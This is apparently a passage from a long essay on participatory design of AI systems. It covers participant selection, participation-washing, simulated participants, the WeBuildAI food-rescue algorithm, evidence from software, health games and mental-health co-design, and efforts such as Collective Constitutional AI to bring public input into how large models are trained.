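Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues studied. One interviewee's approach was to "just talk to some of your friends". Another had started with the people who were easiest to contact, and regretted leaving out those the project most wanted to help.

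Other teams used stand-ins. Teachers played the part of children, actors played patients, and a technology company asked employees who came from the same background as its users. A teacher knows a lot about children, but she may want things from a classroom robot that they don't, such as keeping them quiet. Arnstein raised a further objection to officials picking a few "worthy" poor people for a board. Nobody in the neighbourhood had chosen these members or could hold them to account, and the other members could outvote them.

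Even people who argue for wider participation find it hard to arrange. For *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in Montreal on how to involve citizens in every stage of AI development. Participants wanted decisions to be made closer to the communities they affect. But of the 20 who took part, nine were mainly researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil society advocates. Advocates can speak from long experience of a community, but they are usually more practised at speaking in meetings than its other members.

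Money affects who can come. One of the Montreal participants said that monthly meetings were possible only if the budget paid for childcare and travel. A woman Arnstein quotes said that "nothing ever happens with those damned questions", and that her washing didn't get done while the interviewer earned $3 an hour.

A facilitator can give everyone the same time to speak, as the organisers of the household sound workshop did. This stops one person from dominating but doesn't help those who lack the knowledge to argue back. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds. Their neighbourhood was half black and half white, and the city had planned four for the white part and two for the black part. When black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land and costs. Most of the elected residents evidently didn't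 follow it, and they approved the plan.

Observers from another government office said that other options existed. The residents needed their own expert to point this out. The DEMOS researchers gave the Örebro repair workers such help, but few AI workshops provide it. An engineer who says that a fairer model would be "less accurate" can end a discussion much as the official in Providence did, whether or not the claim is true.

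The organisers' choice of question matters as much as how they run the workshop. If they ask how an AI system should rank job applicants, participants can have a productive discussion without anyone asking whether it should rank applicants at all.

Some affected people never hear about the workshop. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, whose links to AI systems are often indirect. The paper proposes a ladder with three rungs: people must first understand enough to make a decision, then be free to agree or refuse, and finally be able to shape what happens. Someone whose old forum posts help train a chatbot may not understand enough to make a decision about it.

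People in this position sometimes make themselves heard without being invited to take part. Ajmani and colleagues mention the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI, and the Reddit moderators who closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in protest at the company's data deals. Both groups could withhold something a company needed. The mother's visitors, who don't know that they appear on her son's screen, could withhold only their visits.

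### Participation-washing and the replies to it

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI developers against "participation-washing", or presenting a project as participatory when participants had little or no influence on it. They had seen it in other fields. For example, some cities require a workshop before they approve a building project, but the experts may hold it and then ignore what people said.

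"Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning" distinguishes three things that people call participation. The first is work, which people often do without pay or even without knowing it, such as labelling photographs to prove to a website that they are human. The second is consultation, in which experts ask for people's views during a short project. The third is justice, meaning a long partnership that benefits both sides.

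*Power to the People?* (2022) objects to such a broad use of the word "participation", holding that people can participate only if they know they are doing so. Sloane and colleagues include unwitting work in order to argue that companies should ask for consent to such work and pay for it. But a company could also use the broad meaning to claim that millions of people "participated" in its model, when it had only collected their data.

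Sloane and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure how common participation-washing is. Kallina and colleagues' survey shows that limited influence is common, but that isn't participation-washing unless a company presents it as more than it is. For example, a company that shows a finished app to ten customers can honestly call the session "user testing", but calling it "co-design" would be participation-washing.

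Paying participants is the simplest remedy, and it lets people take part who otherwise couldn't afford to. But it doesn't give them a say. Companies pay workers to label images without asking them what the system should be for. Payment can also make it harder to refuse for people who need the money.

Longer involvement gives people time to learn how a system works and to see what became of their suggestions, but it also takes much more of their time and effort. One person interviewed by Delgado and colleagues pointed out that participants "have a life to live", and many workers in the Scandinavian projects found design meetings boring. Sloane and colleagues add that long partnerships are hard to fit with developing products that companies want to sell everywhere.

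An organisation can also agree beforehand which decisions participants will make. Mushkani and colleagues propose giving communities a veto at several stages. This answers the charge most directly, because a company that ignored a veto would be breaking a promise, not just disregarding advice. But a veto also makes the choice of participants more important. Eight people recruited through a company's own contacts could block a system that thousands want, or approve one that harms their neighbours. The people affected would then have good reason to ask who chose those eight.

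All of these promises are easier to check if somebody keeps records. In February 2026 the creator of the atlas published a design for a "participation ledger", a database that links what people contributed to what developers changed. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, gives an example from city planning that works like this:

1. At a public consultation, people notice that an AI system's pictures of a planned space leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger records their concern, how others may use it and what the participants were to be paid.
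2. The developers change the system and link the change to the concern.
3. They add a test, consisting of requests for pictures and a guide for scoring the results.
4. They repeat the test on every new version, and the ledger records the results.
5. If a later version fails, an authorised community representative can issue a "capability voucher", which pauses the picture generator until the developers have fixed it.

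When a test that participants contributed catches a fault, they can also earn "participation credits", which an organisation may convert into payment.

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 already calls for organisations to trace values through to a design. The ledger adds a check that later updates haven't undone this work, and lets someone outside the development team act if the updates have. They can do so only if the organisation has agreed to it, for instance in a contract with a city.

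Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban AI projects to show the need for such records. Three clearly described how they had recruited people, but only one gave the terms of payment. None fully explained which contributions had led to which changes. Some projects may have paid people without mentioning it, but an outsider could not find out.

So far Mushkani has only checked that the ledger's format can hold the necessary information, and no public body has tried it in a working system. He warns that an employer could use the records to identify critics, that people could submit poor tests to earn credits, and that organisations could concentrate on filling in the fields. The ledger also relies on developers to say truthfully why they changed something, so a company could credit a workshop with an improvement it had already planned.

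### Simulated participants

Some researchers now use language models to simulate the people they would otherwise have to recruit. In earlier, more modest projects, people trained a model on their own preferences so that it could vote for them. A researcher on one of these projects told Delgado and colleagues that it was like "trying to hit a moving target", because many people's priorities had changed by the end of the training. That model was at least trained on real people's choices about the question.

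Simulation is attractive mainly because it is cheap and fast. *MetaPersona* (2026) describes a way to create any number of simulated people for less than half a dollar per task. Designers can question them at any hour, which they can't do with an ordinary persona on paper. Simulation might also reveal a harmful design before any real student has to use it, according to *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), which tested simulated students with ADHD. It may also reveal conflicts that a design team has overlooked. For example, *StreetDesignAI* (2026) presents road designers with simulated cyclists who disagree about the same street.

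These benefits depend on how well the simulated people resemble real ones, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human customers in tests of AI customer service and found the simulated ones to be unreliable substitutes that showed demographic biases. A company that tested only with simulated customers could release a system that serves some groups badly. The choice of model also matters. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only one of several models given the same instructions reproduced the expected result that the wording of a question sways economists less than other people.

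Simulated people can also be bland. In *Generating Proto-Personas through Prompt Engineering* (2025), a participant complained that the different characters' needs and goals looked like "the same thing written in a different way". A more vivid character isn't necessarily more accurate. The ADHD study measured whether simulated students behaved consistently, but it notes that a consistent character may be a stereotype that people find more believable because it is consistent.

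Better models may overcome some of these problems. *Synthetic TLX* (2026), a study of whether simulations can predict how demanding people find a task, concludes that they can't yet fully replace human participants, but asks what should happen if they one day can. The answer depends on why one wanted participation. An accurate simulation would weaken the instrumental argument, since designers could get the same information without the meeting, but it wouldn't give people the say they have a right to. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that participants should help to set the agenda, influence the development and have some recourse if things go wrong, and a simulated person can't do any of this on a real person's behalf.

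*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may choose to simulate people because real participation is slower, more expensive or "more resistant". It describes a hypothetical clinic that tries out treatments on a computer model of a patient called Diego and then acts on Diego himself. At the Örebro repair shop, such resistance stopped ISA-KLAR. With a simulation of its repair workers, the railway could have learned that they would hate the system and looked for a better way to persuade them.

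*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) proposes that nobody should simulate a community without its participation. Community members would help choose the scenarios and assumptions before anyone built the model. They would also get the results in plain language and a formal chance to dispute them. Involving them would use up much of the time and money that simulation saves, so it makes most sense for decisions with serious consequences.

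The case for using simulated people to prepare for meeting real ones is stronger. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) treats their answers as practice material, not evidence. The method in *UnexpectedParrots* similarly checks whether people from different backgrounds are likely to understand a question in the same way before a researcher asks it. The camera's designers could use a simulated mother to find out that "Do you value your privacy?" gets a useless answer. The simulation would be much less likely to mention a new friend unless someone had already included one in it.

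## Are systems designed with participants closer to what people value?

There is little direct evidence either way. The best-known project to build an algorithm from participants' own judgements did well when researchers ran it on past data. Most studies with comparison groups come from other fields, such as health games and mental health services, and their results are mixed.

### What would count as evidence

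To answer the question directly, researchers need a finished system, a measure of how well it fits the values of the people it affects, and a system built without those people to compare it with. For example, a camera company could have one team work with older parents and their children for a year while another team worked without them. The company could then randomly assign each family one of the two products and, six months later, ask everyone, including visitors, how they felt about having it in the home.

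Few studies come close to this. The Vienna students, for instance, listed value ideas that were still far from a product. Mushkani and colleagues observe that most participatory AI projects are also brief and leave the main decisions to experts. If a system from such a project fits people's values badly, the workshop may have failed, or the experts may have ignored its results.

A comparison also means paying for two systems, and it is hard to keep everything else equal because nobody knows beforehand what the participants will bring up. If the mother's remark about her new friend leads one team to drop the record of visitors, the researchers have to decide whether to tell the other team.

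It is also hard to measure whether a system is closer to what people value. People who have spent a year helping to design something may like it because they helped, so researchers should also ask people who had no part in it. Those people will disagree with each other, since a camera could suit sons better and their mothers worse.

### Building an algorithm from people's choices

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and caterers can't sell. A dispatcher chooses a food pantry, shelter or other organisation to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day a dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations, and often chose organisations that came easily to mind. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

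The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest recipients, but it was unsure how to balance need against distance. Sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods would get less. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers let the people involved settle this. They recruited three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The work lasted a year, and 15 of the 23 participants completed all the individual sessions.

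The researchers first chose eight factors, mostly from earlier interviews about fairness. These included travel time, the poverty rate in the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since an organisation last received a donation. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the food. One might be 10 minutes away in a comfortable area, and the other 40 minutes away in a poor one.

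From these choices a computer learned a model of each person. The model gives every factor a weight and scores a recipient by multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results:

score = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₈*x*₈

Here the *x*'s describe the recipient on scales from 0 to 1, and the *β*'s are the person's weights. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time and 3 for poverty, and the other factors are equal. A nearby recipient with a travel time of 0.2 and poverty of 0.3 scores −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5. A distant one with a travel time of 0.8 and poverty of 0.9 scores −1.6 + 2.7 = 1.1, so the model ranks the distant one higher. The computer calculates the weights that best explain the person's choices. The calculation allows for people's judgements varying a little from one occasion to the next, so a few inconsistent answers do little harm.

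Participants could also write their own scoring rules, for example by giving up to 30 points for high poverty. They then compared their rules with the model the computer had learned, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model, and five chose their own rules.

### How well the models represented people

The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with published figures, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of choices and the handwritten rules 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an early account by some of the same researchers, had put the learned models' accuracy at roughly 90%.

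Participants sometimes expressed different values when they wrote rules than when they chose between pairs of options. One employee favoured poor neighbourhoods in her rules, but when she chose between pairs, she thought of the daily work and gave more weight to travel time. She decided that the model learned from her choices was closer to what mattered in practice, though the rule-based one appealed to her as a way of pushing herself beyond operational thinking. A man from a recipient organisation trusted his own rules because he thought policy should follow from principles, even though they predicted only 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%.

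Predictive accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure of fit. It shows how closely a model matches what someone does, but that man didn't want his behaviour copied, so the more accurate model would have represented him badly.

### Letting the models vote

When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With *m* options, an option in place *k* gets *m* − *k* points, so with four options first place is worth three points and last place none.

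In this invented example, a dispatcher, a pantry worker and a volunteer each have a model, and four organisations could take the food.

| Recipient | Dispatcher | Pantry worker | Volunteer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Youth club | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Shelter | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Distant pantry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two of the three put the nearby pantry first, but the youth club wins because nobody ranks it below second. The Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, even over a majority's first choice.

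In Pittsburgh, some groups' votes counted for more than others'. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and on average they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. If the three people in the example had votes worth 46, 24 and 19, the nearby pantry would win by 210 points to 197, so the weights can matter as much as the models. Since only three employees shared the staff's 46%, each had about five times as much influence as a volunteer and eight times as much as a donor.

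The participants at least chose these weights themselves, but the group did not include the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people usually don't know where the food comes from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had a university degree.

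A dispatcher makes the final decision. They see the algorithm's top 12 organisations, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and pick one. Participants liked this, partly because a dispatcher may know things like which organisation bakes peach pies.

### What the test on past data showed

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done. *WeBuildAI* gives these results:

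| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Poverty rate in the recipient's area (median) | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Household income in the recipient's area (median) | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Distance (median) | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The algorithm did better than the dispatchers on all of these measures, without sending volunteers further.

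This result is impressive for the algorithm but is weaker evidence for the value of participation. The dispatchers relied on memory, and any program that considers every organisation would probably spread the food more evenly than they did. Picking recipients at random produced a Gini index of 32, lower than the dispatchers' or the algorithm's. The algorithm also favoured poorer areas, which random choice would not have done, but an engineer could have written a formula to do that without consulting anyone.

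A better test of participation would have compared the full algorithm with one built from the staff's views alone. The researchers already had models of the three employees and could have run just those on the same donations. If the results had been nearly identical, the other 20 participants would have made little difference to where the food went.

Participants thought the process made the algorithm fairer. All of them said that including several groups improved their trust in it and in the charity. Contact with the researchers may explain some of this. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after discovering that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors she cared about most.

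The exercise also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared mostly about short drives. Some volunteers gave just as much weight to need. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing only from volunteers who complained. The charity could have acted on what it learned about volunteers without any algorithm.

### What became of the early systems

The published test covered only the simulation. Lee and colleagues named a field trial as their next step, which would have shown whether volunteers signed up for the drives the system suggested and whether dispatchers followed its recommendations.

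Researchers have since used the participants' choices about food in Pittsburgh to study how to combine preferences in general. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses models of 18 of the stakeholders, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses 45 choices from each of 19 participants. This research is useful, but it can't show whether the algorithm served the participants well.

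Value-sensitive algorithm design gives participants a less direct role. Designers interpret what the stakeholders say and settle the trade-offs themselves, whereas the Pittsburgh system used votes from the participants' models. *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the method with algorithms designed to help recruit and settle in new members of WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who look after Wikipedia articles on a particular subject. The method has five steps, beginning with a study of the stakeholders and ending with an evaluation of whether people accept the algorithm, how accurate it is and what effects it has.

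It makes sense to evaluate acceptance as well as accuracy. Haiyi Zhu (2018) points out in *Value Sensitive Algorithm Design* that people often resist an algorithm even after studies have shown that it predicts better than humans do. But measuring both doesn't show what the stakeholders contributed. To find that out, the Wikipedia groups would also have to try an algorithm whose designers had never spoken to them.

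More recent work doesn't fill this gap. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes an algorithm for deciding which projects to fund, which citizens helped to design. The algorithm builds on the Method of Equal Shares, in which every voter gets an equal part of a virtual budget and the supporters of a project pay for it together. A committee of citizens also defined "impact fields", the kinds of benefit they wanted, and these affected which projects got money. Afterwards, each participant received a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share.

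This goes further than the food-rescue simulation because the citizens' definitions helped decide real funding. The receipts also let people check that their votes counted, but the receipts can't show whether people would have been happier with the projects an ordinary vote would have chosen.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) is about AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute. It mentions the Borda count as one way for contributors to govern such a system together, but the researchers themselves assembled and ran the systems they tested. Evidence on measured outcomes has to come from other fields.

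### User involvement in software

Software researchers have studied this question the longest. In *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*, Bano and Zowghi (2014) collected 87 studies from 1980 to 2012, a clear majority of which found that involving users contributed to success. The abstract lists 52 such studies, 12 that found harm and 23 that were uncertain. The body of the article gives 59, 7 and 21, the figures from their preliminary review, *User involvement in software development and system success*.

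Earlier reviews were less favourable. In a review covering 1959 to 1981, 36% of the studies were positive, and in one covering 1982 to 1992, 37% were. Practice may have improved since then, or researchers may have changed what they measured.

This tally is a crude guide, since it counts a small survey as heavily as a large experiment and ignores the size of the effect. Just over half of the 87 studies were surveys and only 11 were experiments. A well-run project with plenty of time may both involve its users and succeed, so a survey could link the two even if involving users didn't cause the success.

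Studies also define "success" differently. Many measured it by users' satisfaction, but Bano and Zowghi report that people can feel satisfied simply because they believe they have some control over the project. The studies that took this psychological view of involvement had the most positive results. Feeling in control has some value, but it may not make the program any better.

More involvement doesn't always help. A study quoted in the review found that users of systems for processing routine transactions were no more satisfied when they had a larger part in the design. Asking them what they needed was apparently enough. Bano and Zowghi warn that user involvement can cause more problems than benefits if nobody manages it carefully.

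### Health games

DeSmet, Thompson and colleagues (2016) had better data in *Is Participatory Design Associated with the Effectiveness of Serious Digital Games*. They gathered 61 evaluations of games that encourage healthy habits, such as eating vegetables or exercising. Every evaluation randomly assigned people to play the game or to be in a control group, so each gave a sound estimate of how well that game worked. The researchers then compared the games by how their makers had involved players.

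The effects are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between the players' average and the control group's, in standard deviations. With a *g* of 0.5, the average player does better than about 69% of the control group, and with a *g* of 0.075, better than about 53%.

| Role of users in the design | Effect on behaviour (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.540 (−0.230 to 1.311) | 4 |
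| Tested a finished version | 0.520 (0.150 to 0.890) | 4 |
| Gave ideas from an early stage or designed parts of the game | 0.075 (0.017 to 0.133) | 14 |

The participatory games changed behaviour significantly less than games that users had only tested. The estimated effect on behaviour of games made without users was high but very uncertain, and didn't differ significantly from that of participatory games. Participatory games also raised players' confidence that they could live healthily less (0.171) than games made without users (0.384). There was no significant difference in the combined effect on knowledge, attitudes and other influences on behaviour.

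This finding doesn't fit the expectation that participation makes products work better, but it doesn't prove that participation made the games worse. Researchers randomly assigned the players, but nobody randomly assigned the games' makers to involve users or not. The four evaluations of user-tested games included only 430 people in total, compared with 8,016 for the participatory games, and small trials often exaggerate effects. DeSmet and colleagues also had no information on whether the makers used players' ideas.

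The effect of participation seems to have depended on which part of the game players helped to design. Games whose challenge they helped to design had a much larger effect on the influences behind behaviour (0.791, compared with 0.192 for the other participatory games). Games whose characters they helped to create had no measurable effect on behaviour. Each comparison rests on four studies, and the researchers made many comparisons, so a few could have been significant by chance. Still, it is plausible that players know better than a designer when a game is too hard, and that a character's appearance has little effect on what players eat.

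### A randomised trial of co-design

In the games research, the makers had decided whether to involve users. *The CORE study* (Palmer, Chondros and colleagues, 2021), an Australian trial, instead randomised when co-design began. It included nine teams that support people with severe mental illness in Victoria. Three teams, chosen at random, started every nine months until all nine had taken part, and the teams still waiting served as the comparison.

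The process was much more thorough than a single workshop. Interviewers asked service users and carers about good and bad experiences, and separate groups of users, carers and staff discussed the bad ones. Participants had six hours of training, which covered the imbalance of power between users and staff. They then held three two-hour meetings to plan improvements. People who had been service users or carers ran the training and the meetings.

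In the trial, 287 service users answered a questionnaire about their recovery, covering things like hope, confidence and willingness to ask for help. Scores could range from 24 to 120. The average was 86.5 before co-design began and 84.7 after. The adjusted difference was −1.70 points (95% interval −3.81 to 0.40). The interval rules out the improvement of about 5.4 points that the researchers were looking for. Quality of life didn't improve either.

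A likely reason is that the changes were small. People had asked for consistent support workers and better coordination between services. They mostly got updated websites, a calendar of events, friendlier voicemail messages and a feedback box near reception. One service appointed a carer to support other carers but didn't keep the role going. The services put some of the new information online, although many service users rarely used email or read the websites. Participants had been ill for an average of 18 years, so a feedback box probably wouldn't do much for them.

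Participants nevertheless said they valued being heard and working together on decisions. Palmer and colleagues mention more than 60 evaluations of similar projects, done without a control group, that documented improvements in patients' experience and in the culture of services. The process may benefit participants and improve a service's culture without measurably improving recovery.

The trial also didn't measure whether the services came closer to what their users valued. Someone who was tired of cold voicemail messages may have liked the new ones without feeling more hopeful about life. The null result for recovery is strong evidence against expecting co-design alone to improve health, but weaker evidence about whether it makes services suit their users better.

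### How far these results carry over to AI

In these studies, participation did little when it affected only the surface of the product, such as a game's characters or a service's website, and the same is probably true of AI. Most of the AI projects that Delgado and colleagues examined let participants influence the interface but not the model. If researchers tested those systems, I would expect mostly small effects, and it would be a mistake to blame participation in general.

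Studies in these fields also compare participation with design that is already well informed. A professional who makes health games without consulting players has usually read research on them and may have made such games before. An AI team may know far less about the people its system affects, as the food charity's staff did about their own volunteers, so participation could add more.

A deeper difference is what counts as success. Health researchers decide that people should eat more vegetables, and players can at best help them achieve that goal. No expert can decide in the same way how many extra miles a volunteer should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood. If the people affected ought to settle that question, then an algorithm that follows their considered answer is better in that respect, regardless of its effect on the Gini index. The null results from health are a reason not to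 promise that participation will also make people healthier, but they don't count against using it to settle questions like this.

The Pittsburgh method suits decisions with a clear list of options and a few factors that people understand. Lee and colleagues used eight factors, and say that systems with hundreds will need new techniques. A chatbot can answer a question in endless ways, so attempts to let the public write rules for language models have had to work differently.

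The effect of co-design is easier to test in AI than in a mental health service, because two versions of an algorithm can process the same 1,760 donations, whereas a service can't treat the same person both with and without co-design. Researchers could build one version from the participants' models and another from the staff's alone, and pick out the donations for which the two versions make different choices. They could then show both choices, unlabelled, to people who had no part in building either version, including some who depend on the food, and ask which they prefer. This wouldn't show what happens when a volunteer declines a long drive, but it would cost much less than a field trial and give the people who eat the food a say that they didn't have in the original project.

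## Can small-group methods guide an AI model used by millions?

Small groups can probably guide particular uses of an AI model that millions of people use, but so far they have had little influence over the model itself. Companies that wanted the public's views have mostly surveyed about a thousand people at a time and made the final decisions themselves.

Workshops work largely because their subject is specific. The heart patients could ask for risks to be described in words because they knew how a number alone can frighten someone. A general-purpose model has no single setting. It may help a teenager with an essay, a nurse with a rota and a lawyer with a contract, and each may want something different from it.

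### The participatory ceiling

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed attempts to involve the public in general-purpose AI models (foundation models). They graded the attempts on Delgado and colleagues' scale from consultation to ownership, and most ranked near the bottom. In the most common method, crowd workers compare pairs of answers and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This is only consultation, because the company decides what counts as a good answer. Projects that wrote rules with the public ranked slightly higher, but participants still had no say in what data the model learned from, what people could use it for or whether to build it.

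Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two causes. One is corporate control. Companies answer to their shareholders, and a community advisory board might criticise them in public. The other is that the models are meant for all kinds of uses. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she will find it much harder to say whether a model should put being respectful ahead of conveying clear intentions in every conversation.

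Suresh and colleagues argue that corporate control is not the only cause, because any central body, even an open-source community, would still be making one model for everybody, far from the places where people use it. On their account, a government that built its own model and let the public run it would face the same problem.

Their remedy is to do most of the participation elsewhere, in a structure with three layers:

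- **The foundation** is the base model.
- **The subfloor** consists of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as health care. Charities, unions or local governments could own it.
- **The surface** is a particular tool in a particular place.

One hypothetical example is software that transcribes and summarises medical appointments. It has to understand many accents and dialects, and a single clinic wouldn't have enough recordings to test it on all of them. Patient organisations could pool recordings from their communities, use them to improve a shared speech model and list the dangers to test for. An organisation in a mostly Black community might ask midwives which errors would matter most in maternity care. Patients and staff at each hospital would then decide whether to use the software in the consulting room at all, and wouldn't have to repeat the tests.

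This keeps much of what makes a workshop useful, including the option to say no. Organisations in the middle layer could also put pressure on the company below them. A journalists' union, for example, might negotiate payment for the articles a model learns from, which a single writer would struggle to do alone.

Even with these layers, someone must still decide how the base model should behave. A model adapted for hospitals inherits the base model's faults, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. Many people also use a general chatbot directly, and a person who asks one about chest pain bypasses both the hospital's discussion and the patient organisations' tests.

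### Whether money could raise the ceiling

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) describe much the same conflict in *Participation versus scale* but are more hopeful about it. (Meg Young worked on both studies.) They see three differences between commercial AI and participatory methods. Companies develop their systems centrally, while participation is spread over many places. Companies deal with a public they can measure, such as a sample of adults, while communities decide for themselves who belongs. And companies tend to want public input because it is useful, while people in the participatory tradition value it for its own sake.

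Young and colleagues call these tensions contingent. Commercial AI grew to its present size through heavy investment, and they argue that participation could grow too if somebody funded the infrastructure it needs.

It matters what people want to scale up. The literature on participatory design often doesn't define scaling, according to the chapter *Scaling Participatory Design*. Money could pay for a thousand local workshops and for people to compare the results. This would help a great deal with the middle layer but less with the base model, because the company would still have to choose a default when participants in Lagos and Lyon wanted different things.

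### Turning votes into training principles

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public what rules a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say the resulting model was, to their knowledge, the first language model trained on principles the public had collectively supplied.

They used a training method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, in a form such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." An AI model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgements steer the training. Researchers can therefore replace the developers' list with the public's and leave everything else alone. They made the public's list as follows:

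1. They recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants used a version of Polis, a website on which people agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. After 30 votes they could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
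3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns, and scored each statement by how far both groups agreed with it.
5. The researchers took the top statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to the model.

The score is the estimated share of one group that agrees, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. The cut-off of about 0.72 gave the public's constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. In this invented example, one group is twice as large as the other, roughly as in the study.

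| Statement (figures invented) | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 93% | 0.86 | Included |
| B | 99% | 65% | 88% | 0.64 | Left out |
| C | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |

Statement B is more popular than C overall, but it fails because a third of the smaller group won't accept it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which leaves out this protection for the smaller group.

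A minority scattered across both groups gets no such protection. Suppose that 10% of each group are disabled, and that all the disabled people reject a statement everyone else likes. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution. A value dam set at 10% would have kept it out if they objected strongly.

The score also favours statements that few people object to. Suresh and colleagues point out that controversial statements dropped out, such as those on whether a model should put individual or collective good first. A workshop would have spent most of its time on that kind of conflict. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, and on a typical statement the agree and disagree votes were about 75 percentage points apart. But people can agree that an AI should be "unbiased" and still disagree about every example. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts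 between principles, though they say this needs much more human input.

### What the public's rules changed

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability.

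Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models were 22 Elo points apart, which means the higher-rated model wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues label the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better, but the difference is small either way.

The models did behave differently in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard one refused to answer. This fits the public's emphasis on objectivity.

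On political questions, the public's model, whose rules came from a representative sample, matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the standard model did. The gap was two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. The people who supplied the rules may have wanted that, since someone with strong political views can still prefer a chatbot that doesn't express any.

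The experiment is good evidence that a company can use rules from the public without making its model less capable, but weaker evidence that the model then behaved as the public wished. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. The raters also came from a separate commercial platform, so the comparison doesn't show which model the people who supplied the rules would have preferred.

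*C3AI* also cites earlier research in which a few general principles were enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific principles steered the details of its behaviour better. Statements that nearly everyone accepts tend to be general, so they may give little guidance on those details.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers in several countries now publish similar documents. These documents at least give the public something definite to criticise.

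For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave their views on how the company's models should behave. About a third lived in the United States. All participants had to be able to read English, but they could explain their answers in their own language.

OpenAI showed each participant between five and 20 chatbot requests on which people might reasonably disagree, rather than asking them to read the Spec. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking. Although OpenAI chose the requests, this method kept more of the context than Anthropic's experiment did, and it is easier to judge an answer to a particular question than a rule for all questions.

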